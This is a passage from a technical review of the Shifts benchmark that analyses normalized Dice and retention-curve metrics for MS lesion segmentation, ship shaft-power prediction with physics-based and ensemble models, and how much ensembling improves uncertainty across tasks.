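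Normalized Dice removes this difference by multiplying the false positives by a factor $k$, which differs from patient to patient. The factor is chosen so that precision at this extreme setting is the same reference value $r$ for everyone. For a patient with lesion load $\ell$,

$$\frac{\ell}{\ell+k(1-\ell)} = r \quad\Rightarrow\quad k=\frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{\ell}{1-\ell}$$

The same $k$ then applies at the threshold that the model really uses:

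$$\text{nDice}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+k\,FP+FN}$$

Malinin and colleagues set $r$ to 0.1%, roughly the average lesion load. The table shows results for a model with a precision and recall of 0.7, and therefore an ordinary Dice of 0.70, for every patient.

| Lesion load | Factor $k$ | Adjusted precision | Normalized Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

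The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, though Malinin and colleagues describe it as a geometric mean. In the last row, the geometric mean would be 0.36.

The correction is exact if a model wrongly marks a fixed share of all healthy voxels. A patient with a lesion load of 1% would then have ten times as many correctly marked voxels as a patient with a load of 0.1%, and about the same number of false ones. Multiplying the false ones by ten makes normalized Dice equal to the ordinary Dice that the model would get at a load of 0.1%. But real mistakes probably cluster along the edges of lesions, so their number grows with the lesions. The correction is then too large and underrates the model on patients with severe disease, as in the last row.

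Raina, Molchanova and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Bias in the Dice Similarity Coefficient*, tested the metric on the in-domain evaluation scans and the Ljubljana scans. For a UNET ensemble, the rank correlation between a patient's score and lesion load was 0.48 with Dice and 0.06 with normalized Dice. For an ensemble of UNETRs, which use a transformer, it fell from 0.58 to 0.11. They also split the patients into two halves by lesion load. The UNET's Dice was 0.50 in the half with the lower loads and 0.65 in the other, while normalized Dice was 0.58 and 0.62. (The loads they give for the two halves, 4% and 25%, must be about a hundred times too high, since their own range for all the scans is roughly 0.02% to 0.5%.)

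The correction is less even on the separate parts of the dataset. Malinin and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation from 0.44 to −0.10 on the in-domain evaluation scans and from 0.40 to 0.18 at Lausanne, but only from 0.57 to 0.46 at Ljubljana. A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that a score is fair, because large lesions may be easier to outline, in which case removing the whole relationship would hide a true difference in performance.

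The metric is also easy to miscalculate. The average training patient has 8.6 millilitres of lesions, or 8,600 voxels. For this to be 0.1% of the total, the image must have about 8.6 million voxels, but a brain has fewer than 1.5 million, so the load seems to be calculated over a volume that includes the empty space around the brain. Anyone who calculates it within the brain alone while keeping $r$ at 0.1% will get a $k$ about six times as large and much lower scores.

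For a single UNET, ordinary Dice is 14.7 points lower on Lausanne scans than on in-domain scans, while normalized Dice is 11.8 points lower. About a fifth of the apparent loss was due to the smaller lesion volumes at Lausanne.

### UNET, UNETR and their ensembles

The main baseline is a UNET, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in steps to take in its context and then enlarges it to mark details. UNETR replaces the shrinking half with a transformer. Whole scans are too large for training, so Malinin and colleagues cut 32 cubes from each scan, each 96 voxels wide and centred on a lesion. At test time, they run the network on overlapping cubes that cover the whole scan and average its probabilities where the cubes overlap.

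They formed deep ensembles from five networks of each kind, and used UNETs trained with dropout for Monte Carlo dropout.

| Model | Normalized Dice, in-domain | Normalized Dice, Ljubljana | Normalized Dice, Lausanne | R-AUC, in-domain | R-AUC, Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNET, single | 67.6 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 2.77 | 9.87 |
| UNET, ensemble | 68.9 | 50.9 | 57.5 | 1.76 | 7.40 |
| UNET with dropout, single | 63.9 | 48.4 | 54.4 | 2.66 | 9.71 |
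| UNET with dropout, Monte Carlo | 61.8 | 44.7 | 50.1 | 2.52 | 7.89 |
| UNETR, single | 69.3 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 1.95 | 6.47 |
| UNETR, ensemble | 71.4 | 53.5 | 59.5 | 0.63 | 2.88 |

The UNETR ensemble does best in every column, but its score drops about as much as the UNET ensemble's between in-domain scans and Lausanne (11.9 points against 11.4). Ensembling adds only one to three points to accuracy. It has a much larger effect on R-AUC, which it reduces at Lausanne by 25% for the UNET and 55% for the UNETR.

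Training with dropout made the UNET less accurate, and Malinin and colleagues suspect that the network was too small for a dropout rate of 50%. Leaving dropout on at test time reduced accuracy further but improved the uncertainty estimates. At Lausanne, normalized Dice fell from 54.4 to 50.1, while R-AUC improved from 9.71 to 7.89. They take this as evidence that measuring knowledge uncertainty is useful.

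That reading is less certain because the single networks used entropy as their uncertainty score, while the ensembles used reverse mutual information, which measures disagreement among the members. The change of score probably explains little, because *Novel structural-scale uncertainty measures and error retention curves* (Molchanova, Raina and colleagues, 2022) compared six scores for the same UNET ensemble, and the best and worst differed by only 0.16 points in area. Averaging several runs therefore seems to order the voxels better, whichever score is used. For a hospital that relies on the mask itself, however, four points of lost accuracy may matter more than a better R-AUC.

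The results look worse when measured by whole lesions than by voxels. Malinin and colleagues counted a lesion as found only if the intersection over union (IoU) was above 0.5. IoU is the number of voxels in both the model's and the experts' outlines divided by the number in either. The UNETR ensemble's F1 score for lesions was 35.6% in-domain and 18.9% at Lausanne, and the UNET ensemble's was 27.7% and 16.7%. The criterion is strict for tiny lesions, where a few voxels decide whether the lesion counts as found. But the number of lesions matters for diagnosis, and the competition ranking didn't include it.

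### Why scoring by voxel flatters a model

For this task, the error-retention curve orders the voxels within one scan, rather than separate predictions such as temperatures, as in the other tasks. Malinin and colleagues replaced the predicted voxels with the experts' labels, starting with the most uncertain, and recalculated normalized Dice after each step. They measured the area between the resulting curve and a perfect score, then averaged the curves over patients.

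Almost all voxels are healthy and easy to classify, so this area is small for nearly any sensible model. Suppose a brain has 1.3 million voxels, of which 3,300 are lesion voxels (about the Lausanne average), and a model segments it with a precision and recall of 0.7. The model makes 1,980 mistakes, which is 0.15% of the voxels. Even if its uncertainty scores only narrow the mistakes down to the most uncertain 2% of voxels, where one in 13 is wrong, the curve reaches a perfect score by 98% retention. With ordinary Dice, the area is then at most 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

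Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that every model beats random ordering by a wide margin because it correctly assigns low uncertainty to the large healthy regions. According to the Shifts Project, the competition used only foreground voxels, which removed the empty space around the head but left the healthy brain tissue.

As a result, the metric hardly separates one uncertainty score from another. In the 2023 paper by Molchanova and colleagues, the area under the Dice curve for in-domain scans was 80.9 with random ordering and 99.9 with perfect ordering. All four scores they tested for the baseline ensemble gave areas between 99.05 and 99.17.

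A second problem is that the curve uses only the order of voxels within one scan, although the benchmark aims to compare scores across familiar and shifted inputs. A model could be equally uncertain about a Lyon scan that it segments well and a Lausanne scan that it segments badly, and R-AUC would not penalise it.

### Uncertainty for lesions and whole patients

A doctor is more likely to ask whether a lesion is real, or whether to trust a patient's mask at all, than to ask about one voxel. The usual approach is to average the voxel uncertainty scores over the lesion or the brain. But voxel uncertainty is highest along lesion borders, so it reflects doubt about where a lesion ends more than doubt about whether there is one.

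In their 2022 paper, Molchanova and colleagues proposed measuring instead how far the members of an ensemble disagree about the outline of a lesion. Let $L$ be a lesion in the ensemble's mask and $L_m$ the lesion in member $m$'s mask that overlaps it most. The lesion's uncertainty is then

$$\text{LSU}=1-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\text{IoU}(L,L_m)$$

If three of the five ensemble members outline a lesion with an IoU of 0.8 and the other two see nothing there, the average IoU is 0.48 and the uncertainty is one minus that, or 0.52. The 2023 paper added an uncertainty for the patient, which applies the same formula to all the lesion voxels in a scan.

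They also adapted the retention curve to lesions and patients. The lesion curve tracks the share of predicted lesions that are real as the most uncertain predictions are replaced with the true answer. The patient curve tracks average Dice as the most uncertain patients' scores are replaced with a perfect score, so it does compare scans with one another.

The table shows their results for the baseline UNET ensemble, converted to the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for random ordering and 1 for perfect ordering. Entropy is computed from the ensemble's averaged prediction.

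| Level | Uncertainty score | In-domain | Ljubljana and Lausanne | Basel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel | Entropy | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Lesion | Disagreement on the outline | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lesion | Average voxel entropy | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Patient | Disagreement on the whole mask | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Patient | Average voxel entropy | −0.43 | −0.49 | −0.60 |

For lesions, disagreement is only slightly better than average entropy. In the 2022 paper, it scored 42.65 against 42.60, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter in a clinic. The advantage disappeared with nnU-Net, a stronger network that configures itself for each dataset. No such score can help with lesions that the ensemble misses, because there is no predicted lesion to score.

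Uncertainty measures differ widely in how well they rank patients' scans by segmentation quality. Averaging voxel entropy over the brain does worse than random ordering, so a clinic that used it to choose scans for checking would tend to pick the ones the model had segmented well. This is probably because patients with many lesions have more uncertain border voxels but also higher ordinary Dice scores. Disagreement on the whole mask had a rank correlation with Dice of −0.81 on both the in-domain and the shifted scans, and of −0.86 at Basel. It also needs no labels from the new hospital, so it is the most practical warning signal tested on this data.

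Part of that correlation may also come from lesion load. When a patient has only a few tiny lesions, two models' masks overlap poorly even if the models broadly agree, and Dice is low too. Repeating the test with normalized Dice would show how much of the correlation remains. In one case, the correlation also depended on the model. On 110 scans of patients with white matter damage from vascular disease, it was −0.83 for the baseline ensemble but only −0.46 for nnU-Net.

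### The 2022 lesion track

According to the Shifts Project's *Track 1*, the competition's baseline was an ensemble of three UNETs, while the baseline in the Shifts 2.0 paper has five. This difference matters when comparing old competition scores with the published tables.

At least one team put code online that built on the organisers' baseline. But the organisers do not seem to have published an account of the winners and their methods, as Yandex Research did in 2021, so there is no evidence on whether any entry beat the UNETR ensemble. That ensemble was not the official baseline, but it had a far better R-AUC than the UNETs.

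### Later studies of segmentation across sites

nnU-Net gives the clearest improvement on the Shifts baselines. In the 2023 paper, published in a journal in 2025, Molchanova and colleagues trained an ensemble of five nnU-Nets on the same 33 scans. The ensemble's normalized Dice was 74.1 in-domain and 60.3 on the Ljubljana and Lausanne scans combined, compared with 68.9 and 53.3 for the UNET ensemble. Averaging the published UNETR results over the same 99 shifted scans gives about 58. As in translation, a better network raised accuracy more than ensembling did, but the gap between familiar and shifted scans remained large.

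*Soft Dice Confidence* (2024) uses the pretrained Shifts UNET for a related problem, choosing which segmentations to keep and which to pass to a person. It treats Ljubljana as the shifted test set, which avoids having to submit a model for the hidden scans. Results on Ljubljana are not comparable with scores on Lausanne, where patients have a fifth of the lesion volume.

*Interpretability of Uncertainty* (2024) examines what makes a model uncertain about lesions in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which are harder to segment. The model was more uncertain about elongated and irregular lesions and less uncertain about bright ones. Together with the quality of the prediction, such features explained up to 66% of the variation in uncertainty. Doctors also find bright lesions easier to confirm, so the model's uncertainty at least partly matches clinical judgement.

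The most recent figures, from March 2026, are in Wizwand's list of benchmark scores, *White-Matter Lesion Segmentation on MSLJ unseen (test)*. It gives scores for models tested on what appear to be the Ljubljana scans, which were not in their training data. The scores are in ordinary Dice, and the single Shifts UNET reached 49.9 on that measure at Ljubljana.

| Model | Dice | Lesions found | Predicted lesions that are false |
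|---|---|---|---|
| LST-AI (T1 and FLAIR scans) | 74.2 | 61.7% | – |
| nnU-Net with self-supervised training | 57.4 | 47.9% | 27.3% |
| nnU-Net | 52.3 | 38.9% | 15.1% |
| nnU-Net without data augmentation | 47.5 | 37.5% | 47.6% |

Self-supervised training, in which a network learns from scans without expert marks, helped the nnU-Net find more lesions but also produced more false ones. Data augmentation, which varies the training scans artificially, cut the share of false lesions by two-thirds. LST-AI comes close to the agreement of 0.78 among Ljubljana's annotators, which suggests that a model can segment these scans well without having trained on them. However, the models in the list may differ in the amount of training data as well as in design.

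## Ship power estimation with a fouled hull and stronger winds

The ship task has about 531,000 training records, all from one cargo ship. A model predicts the power at the propeller shaft from a table row describing the ship and the sea at a given minute. The data are tabular, as in the weather task, but no column contains a forecast of shaft power.

The inputs are the ship's draft (how deep the hull sits) at bow and stern, its speed through the water, its acceleration, the wind and currents relative to the ship, the wave height, and the time since its last cleaning in dry dock. The speed comes from an onboard sensor, the draft from the crew's daily reports, and the wind, waves and currents from a weather company. A torquemeter on the shaft measures the true power.

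Speed affects power most, because power rises roughly with the cube of speed. Going from 14 to 16 knots takes about 49% more power. Fouling, the growth of marine life on the hull, adds resistance, so the ship needs more power over time to keep the same speed.

### What a wrong estimate costs

DeepSea uses models of this kind to plan routes that save fuel. If a model overestimates the power, the ship burns more fuel carrying the surplus, and if it underestimates the power, the ship could run out in the middle of the ocean. Malinin and colleagues also warn that a planner with a wrong model could set speeds that are too high for the weather or that push the engine into ranges its operators must avoid.

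On the shifted data, the best baseline's power estimates are off by 8% on average. If it underestimated by that much throughout a voyage, fuel calculated to last 20 days would run out after about 18 and a half. Errors caused by passing waves would partly cancel out over a voyage, but errors caused by fouling would not, because fouling always adds resistance.

### One ship, split by time and wind

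DeepSea recorded the data every minute over four years and removed extreme outliers and periods when the ship was stationary. The canonical partition splits the rest by time and by true wind speed.

| Part | Wind (knots) | Period | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0–19 | 39.4 months after a cleaning | 530,706 |
| In-domain development | 0–19 | Same as training | 18,368 |
| In-domain evaluation | 0–19 | Same as training | 47,227 |
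| Shifted development | 19–26 | More recent, 6.6 months | 18,368 |
| Shifted evaluation | 19–40 | Most recent, 18 months | 47,227 |

The three periods add up to 64 months, which is more than four years, so either they overlap or one of the figures is wrong.

Wind speed is a proxy for unmeasured sea conditions, since strong winds usually come with rough seas. Time is a proxy for fouling and for sensors that slowly lose their calibration. Wind speed and time change together in the shifted sets, so we cannot tell from the official scores which one hurts model performance more.

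The ship was not cleaned during the period, so the time since dry dock increases steadily with the date. A model can use it to learn the effect of fouling, but also the effect of anything else that changed over those years, such as the ship's routes. The record contains no freshly cleaned hull at a later date, so the benchmark cannot test whether a model would predict power accurately after the next cleaning. Data from one ship also cannot show whether a method that works on this hull and engine would work on others.

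The in-domain scores are probably too good, because the evaluation records come from the same months and winds as the training records. Rubachev and colleagues found the same kind of leakage in the weather data. It is probably worse in the ship data, because the records are one minute apart instead of three hours.

### The simulated ship

Malinin and colleagues also made a synthetic version of the data. They kept the same kinds of input and the same partition but calculated power with a physics simulator. The simulator calculates the hull's resistance in calm water from its shape, draft and speed, then adds the resistance from wind, waves and fouling. It finds the power by solving for the point at which the propeller's thrust balances the total resistance.

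They added noise to this power $y$, in two parts that grow with the power and with the wind speed $w$:

$$y' = y + \varepsilon_{\text{power}} + \varepsilon_{\text{wind}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{power}} = 0.025\,y, \qquad \sigma_{\text{wind}} = 25\,w$$

Power is in kilowatts and wind in knots. At 16 MW and in a wind of 12 knots, the two noise terms have standard deviations of 400 and 300 kW, which combine to 500 kW. A power of 16 MW is about typical for this ship, judging by the absolute and percentage errors. The noise grows with the wind so that uncertainty is higher in the shifted data, as it is at sea.

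The inputs have noise too, including 0.25 knots on the speed. At 16 knots, that changes the power by almost 5%, or 750 kW, which brings the total noise to about 900 kW. The best ensembles have an in-domain error of about 1,070 kW on the synthetic data, so most of that error is probably noise that no model could predict. Models that differ in quality therefore get similar scores on the synthetic data.

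### How uniform sampling exposes false patterns

Captains slow down in storms, so a model trained on their voyages could learn to associate storms with low power. A test on more voyages by the same captains would not reveal this mistake. The simulator allows a better test because it can calculate power for conditions the ship never met.

In an invented example, a ship's power in calm weather, in kilowatts, is four times the cube of its speed in knots, and a storm adds 3 MW. The ship always travels at 16 knots in calm weather and 10 in storms. A faulty model predicts power from the weather alone.

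| Speed | Weather | In the ship's records? | True power | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 knots | Calm | Yes | 16.4 MW | 16.4 MW |
| 10 knots | Storm | Yes | 7.0 MW | 7.0 MW |
| 16 knots | Storm | No | 19.4 MW | 7.0 MW |
| 10 knots | Calm | No | 4.0 MW | 16.4 MW |

The faulty model predicts power perfectly on the ship's own records but is useless on the other two rows. A route planner searches every combination of speed and weather for the cheapest one, so it tends to pick combinations where the model underestimates the power. Here it would pick the third row and send the ship through the storm at full speed.

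The generalization set contains 2.5 million combinations of input values. Malinin and colleagues drew each input independently and uniformly from a fixed range, such as 5 to 23 knots for speed, 0 to 40 knots for wind and 0 to 6 metres for waves, and used the simulator to calculate the power. Fast ships are therefore as common in storms as slow ones. They describe the set as covering the convex hull of possible conditions, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Independent sampling fills a larger, box-shaped region that includes every combination of extreme values, and they acknowledge that some combinations may be physically impossible. A hull that sits 8 metres deep at the bow and 15 at the stern, for example, would be unusual.

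### Four kinds of network

All four baselines predict a mean and a standard deviation for the power, and the uncertainty score is the total variance. Three of them use a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 20 units.

The plain network uses this design unchanged, and a second baseline adds Monte Carlo dropout. The third uses variational inference, which learns a normal distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Its loss penalises both poor fit to the data and distributions far from a preset one. Each prediction draws a new set of weights, so repeated runs on the same input give different answers, and their spread measures knowledge uncertainty.

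The fourth is DeepSea's "symbolic" model, a network with known physics built in, such as the cubic relationship between speed and power. It is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how much physics it contains.

Malinin and colleagues trained ten copies of each kind of model. They ran every dropout and variational network ten times per prediction, so each of those ensembles averages 100 outputs. The table gives the results on the evaluation data, with RMSE in kilowatts and R-AUC in units of 100,000 kW². The R-AUC on real data pools in-domain and shifted records.

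| Model | RMSE, real in-domain | RMSE, real shifted | RMSE, generalization set | R-AUC, real | R-AUC, generalization set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, single | 1,296 | 1,985 | 1,487 | 10.97 | 5.27 |
| Plain, ensemble | 1,264 | 1,928 | 1,427 | 9.52 | 4.20 |
| Dropout, single | 1,271 | 1,954 | 1,526 | 10.00 | 5.39 |
| Dropout, ensemble | 1,248 | 1,925 | 1,498 | 9.28 | 4.97 |
| Variational, single | 1,255 | 1,916 | 1,458 | 9.57 | 4.53 |
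| Variational, ensemble | 1,243 | 1,895 | 1,446 | 9.13 | 4.32 |
| Physics, single | 1,403 | 2,366 | 1,213 | 17.51 | 4.55 |
| Physics, ensemble | 1,393 | 2,341 | 1,204 | 13.56 | 4.41 |

The variational ensemble has the lowest error on the real shifted data, but it beats the other two ordinary networks by less than 2%. On the shifted development set it came third, with an error of 1,514 kW against 1,484 kW for the plain ensemble. The three kinds of network are about equally good on this task.

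Even the best of them is often far off. A prediction counts as acceptable if it is within 500 kW of the truth, about 3% of typical power. The variational ensemble's F1@95% of 0.477 on the shifted data implies that only 30% to 32% of its predictions there are acceptable, compared with 43% to 47% in-domain.

Its error rises by 52% from in-domain to shifted data on the real ship, but by only 3% on the simulated one, although wind and time shift in the same way in both datasets. The simulation's inputs include nearly everything that affects the power, and with such inputs the networks evidently can extend what they have learned to stronger winds and a dirtier hull. Most of the increase in error on the real ship therefore probably comes from things the simulator leaves out, such as unmeasured sea conditions, sensor drift or fouling that does not follow the formulas.

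### Physics helps in strange conditions and hurts in ordinary ones

The physics model has the highest error of the four on the real shifted data, 24% above the variational ensemble's, but the lowest on the generalization set, 17% below the ensemble's. Malinin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. The ordinary networks can use any pattern in the real data, which lowers their error on voyages like those in the records but makes them less reliable when a pattern no longer holds. The built-in formulas restrict what the physics model can learn, so it misses real effects they don't cover but fails less badly in unfamiliar conditions.

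This explanation fits the numbers, but the generalization set also favours the physics model because DeepSea built both the model and the simulator that generated the correct power values, and the two share assumptions about how ships behave. The model might do less well on real ships that depart from those assumptions. It was also the least stable model on the real shifted data, where the errors of its ten copies had a standard deviation of 304 kW, compared with 32 kW for the variational networks.

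The paper reports no comparison between the simulator's power and the measured power. Such a comparison would have helped show how far the simulator's physics can be trusted for this ship.

Taking uncertainty scores into account changes the ranking of the models on the generalization set. The plain ensemble has a higher error than the physics ensemble, 1,427 kW against 1,204, but a slightly better R-AUC, 4.20 against 4.41. The variational ensemble also has a better R-AUC than the physics ensemble. Ordering predictions at random would give an R-AUC of half the average squared error. The plain ensemble's R-AUC is 41% of that value and the physics ensemble's is 61%, so the plain ensemble makes larger errors but its uncertainty scores are better at identifying them.

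The same calculation on the real data gives 71% to 73% for all four ensembles, so the scores are much less informative there. If the extra error comes from factors that the inputs don't record, such as a miscalibrated sensor, the networks cannot detect it.

### Would a route planner use the uncertainty?

In route planning, no expert can correct doubtful predictions, because they concern conditions that the ship has not yet met. The planner could instead avoid routes where the model's uncertainty is high. Suppose one route is predicted to need 300 tonnes of fuel, give or take 10, and another 290, give or take 60. A planner that used only the predictions would choose the second route. If it added the uncertainty to each prediction as a safety margin, it would compare 310 tonnes with 350 and choose the first.

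Malinin and colleagues say they don't know how a route optimiser would use the estimates, or whether to judge the result by a real ship's fuel use or by something else. They left these questions for later work, and no study that has since used the ship data addresses them. The advantage of the plain networks on the generalization set is therefore theoretical for now. In unusual conditions, a company whose planner ignores uncertainty would do better with the physics model.

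### The 2022 ship power track

According to the Shifts Project's official task page, *Track 2*, competitors had to beat an ensemble of ten Monte Carlo dropout networks. The dropout ensemble in the results table has the same design.

A team from IBM Research in Dublin won the competition, beating the baseline by 13%, according to Clean Shipping International's *Free AI Benchmarking to Help Shipping Companies in Environmental Compliance* (June 2023). The announcement does not name the metric. If it was R-AUC, which decided the ranking, and the baseline scored the same as in the paper, the winning score was about 8.1.

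The team trained a separate ensemble for each band of wind speed, an idea from its earlier work on wind turbines. In DeepSea's interview *IBM Research Dublin, winner of the Shifts Challenge 2023* (2023), team member Shivani Tomar attributed most of the improvement to this approach and part to tuning the networks' settings. She did not explain which ensemble handled winds above 19 knots, which are absent from the training set.

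Tomar called the approach an obvious choice because the organisers had created the shift by splitting the data by wind. The benchmark assumes that nobody knows in advance how the data will shift, but competitors could see this from the published partition, and the winners used that information. A ship's operator also knows the wind, so the method is usable at sea, but its success is weak evidence that it would handle an unknown kind of shift. Tomar herself criticised the evaluation for covering only extreme conditions and suggested testing on several scenarios.

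The organisers seem to have published only the winner's name and this outline of the method, with no full ranking.

### Later research on the ship data

The evaluation sets are still hidden, so later researchers have tested on other parts of the data. Their scores are not comparable with the baselines' or with each other.

*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) re-split the public records by wind and time and compared ordinary network training with nine methods meant to improve robustness. These methods generally rely on domain labels, which the Shifts paper had ruled out. None clearly beat ordinary training. On the real shifted records, ordinary training had an average absolute error of 1,576 kW, with a spread of 133 kW between runs, and the best alternative had an error of 1,531 kW.

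With ordinary training, performance was 58% worse on shifted records than on in-domain records for the real data, and 7% worse for the synthetic data. The baselines showed the same contrast on a different split.

Kolesnikov's most useful result shows how the choice of validation data affects a model's error. When he chose the settings that did best on in-domain validation records, the error was 619 kW on in-domain test records and 2,253 kW on shifted ones. When he chose the settings that did best on shifted validation records, the errors were 996 kW and 1,576 kW. Tuning only on in-domain data therefore gave a model with 38% lower error on in-domain records but 43% higher error on shifted ones.

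A model that does better on shifted validation data can still do worse on shifted test data. Three more elaborate networks, including the FT-Transformer that did well in the weather task, had lower errors than the simple network on the shifted validation records (568 to 582 kW against 628 kW) but higher errors on the shifted test records (1,883 to 2,215 kW against 1,576 kW).

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2025) got a clearer gain in *Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* with DIPNet, a method that adds a learned amount of random noise to the input of every layer and averages several runs. The noise makes the network's output vary more smoothly with its inputs. On the real shifted development set, DIPNet cut the squared error of a network with four layers of 400 units by 38%, and that of a network with 100 units per layer by 22%. The smaller network did better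 with or without the noise, which fits Kolesnikov's finding that simple networks perform best under this shift.

DIPNet produces several different outputs for each input, as Monte Carlo dropout does, so the spread of these outputs could serve as an uncertainty score. Hao and colleagues measured only the error, and Kolesnikov did not evaluate uncertainty either.

### Ship power research in 2025 and 2026

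Researchers working with other ships have tried to keep the physics without losing accuracy. In *Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction*, Bourchas and Papalambrou (2026) start from a ship's sea trials, which are calm-water tests done before it enters service. The trials give one curve of power against speed $V$, $P = cV^n$, for the loaded ship and another for the nearly empty ship. Linear interpolation between the two curves gives a baseline for the drafts in between. A machine learning model then predicts only the difference between this baseline and the measured power.

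This helps boosted trees, for example, because they cannot extrapolate. On their own, their predicted power stops rising at the fastest speed in the training data. In the hybrid, only the correction levels off, and the sea-trial curve keeps rising.

The hybrids paid for this with slightly worse scores on ordinary test data.

| Learning system | RMSE without sea-trial baseline | RMSE with it |
|---|---|---|
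| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 195 kW | 208 kW |
| Plain network | 225 kW | 284 kW |
| Network trained to respect the speed–power law | 212 kW | 229 kW |

This resembles the trade-off in Shifts, in that adding physics to the model reduces accuracy in familiar conditions, but the evidence that it helps in unfamiliar ones is weaker. Bourchas and Papalambrou had five months of data from one ship, split them at random, and judged performance at unfamiliar speeds from plots, without reporting numerical errors.

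*Physics-guided Neural Network-based Shaft Power Prediction for Vessels* (2025) builds formulas for calm-water, wave and wind resistance into a neural network. On four cargo ships of similar size, this network had lower errors than the formulas alone or a plain network, though on some ships the two networks were about equal. The physics-guided network made large errors when power suddenly rose or fell. The Shifts physics model, by contrast, did worse than plain networks on real data, so the outcome may depend on how the physics enters the model and how far the network can correct it.

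Neither study measures how well a model's uncertainty estimates match its errors. The closest recent evidence comes from *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026), which tested 12 uncertainty methods on seven engineering datasets, one of which required predictions at ship speeds above the training range. Each method gave an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Under the hardest shifts, the intervals from the 11 methods that always gave an answer contained it only 40% to 75% of the time on average, and none of these methods was reliably better than the others. Like Kolesnikov, Lawal and colleagues found that tuning on familiar data did not help under a hard shift.

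Their ensembles ranked the errors correctly but understated their size. Such an ensemble would get a good R-AUC in Shifts, because R-AUC depends only on the ranking, but a captain who used its uncertainty to decide how much spare fuel to load would load too little.

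## Ensembles and other uncertainty methods across the five tasks

Ensembles beat single models in nearly all of the Shifts baselines, but the size of the gain varies widely. Ensembling lowers R-AUC by 1% in translation and by 55% for one of the lesion networks, but raises it in one motion baseline.

The table compares one main baseline for each of the five tasks. The drop on shifted data is for the ensemble. R-AUC covers the pooled evaluation data, except in the lesion task, where it covers only the shifted scans from Lausanne.

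| Task and baseline | Shift | Output | Drop on shifted data | Gain from ensembling | Best uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, CatBoost | New season, colder climates | A number | RMSE up 56% | Shifted RMSE down 9%, R-AUC down 42% | Total variance or EPKL for errors, EPKL for shift |
| Translation, Transformer | Reddit comments instead of news | A sentence | BLEU down 28% | Reddit BLEU up 0.5 points, R-AUC down 1% | Average log-likelihood (the only one tested on errors) |
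| Motion, behavioural cloning | New cities, some bad weather | Up to five paths | cNLL up 64% | Shifted cNLL down 4%, R-AUC down 18% | Error regression for errors, gradient size for shift |
| Lesions, UNET | New hospitals and patients | A mask of voxels | Normalized Dice down 16% | Normalized Dice up 1.7 points, R-AUC down 25% | Nearly a tie for voxels, disagreement on the mask for patients |
| Ship power, plain network | Stronger winds, later dates | A number | RMSE up 53% | Shifted RMSE down 3%, R-AUC down 13% | Total variance (the only one tested) |

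The percentages in the fourth column are not directly comparable because they are based on different metrics. For example, cNLL grows with the square of the distance, while weightedADE, which is in metres, rises by only 26% for the same motion ensemble.

Malinin and colleagues consider a finding more reliable if it holds on every task than if it comes from only one, because a model can do well by chance on any fixed set of samples. By that standard, the most reliable finding here is that all the baselines perform worse under distributional shift.

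### Separating ranking from accuracy

R-AUC falls if a model makes smaller errors and also if its uncertainty scores rank the errors better. The two effects can be separated, because useless uncertainty scores give an R-AUC of about half the average error. The saving is the share by which a model's R-AUC falls below that value:

$$\text{saving} = 1-\frac{\text{R-AUC}}{\tfrac{1}{2}\times\text{average error}}$$

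The CatBoost ensemble for temperature prediction has an RMSE of 2.00, so its mean squared error is 4.00 and ordering its predictions at random would give an R-AUC of 2.00. Its actual R-AUC is 1.335, which is 33% lower.

The Shifts papers don't report savings. The figures below are arithmetic on their published evaluation scores.

| Task and model | Saving, single model | Saving, ensemble | Change in R-AUC from ensembling |
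|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, CatBoost | 1% | 33% | −42% |
| Temperature, FT-Transformer | 34% | 37% | −16% |
| Precipitation, CatBoost | 19% | 23% | −9% |
| Precipitation, FT-Transformer | 22% | 25% | −8% |
| Translation, Transformer | 5% | 5% | −1% |
| Motion, behavioural cloning | 62% | 68% | −18% |
| Motion, flow | 48% | 47% | +6% |
| Ship power, plain | 22% | 28% | −13% |
| Ship power, dropout | 26% | 29% | −7% |
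| Ship power, variational | 27% | 29% | −5% |
| Ship power, physics | 8% | 27% | −23% |

In the ship rows, a "single" dropout or variational network already averages ten runs of one trained network.

Rounding makes the smallest reductions in squared error from ensembling uncertain. The single CatBoost model's RMSE is published as 2.16, so the true reduction for CatBoost could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.0%. The single-model scores are also averages over several seeds, and squaring an average RMSE slightly understates the average squared error. This matters most for the physics model, whose scores vary widely between seeds. Correcting for it raises that model's reduction from 7.7% to 8.5%.

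The lesion task is left out because the calculation needs an average of separate errors, and Dice is a ratio. Its retention curves also rank the voxels within a single scan, so almost any network would show a large improvement just by assigning low uncertainty to healthy tissue.

### Every task has its own ceiling

The largest possible reduction in R-AUC depends on how unequal the errors are, so reductions of 68% in motion prediction and 5% in translation don't mean that the motion model's uncertainty scores are 13 times as good. The largest possible reduction equals the errors' Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The coefficient is 0 if all errors are the same size and approaches 1 if a few predictions account for all the error. For squared errors of 9, 4, 1, 1 and 0, it is 0.56, so perfect ordering lowers the R-AUC by 56%, from 1.5 to 0.66.

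When each prediction is either right or wrong, the maximum saving equals the accuracy. The CatBoost ensemble classifies precipitation with 57% accuracy and has a saving of 23%, which is 40% of the maximum.

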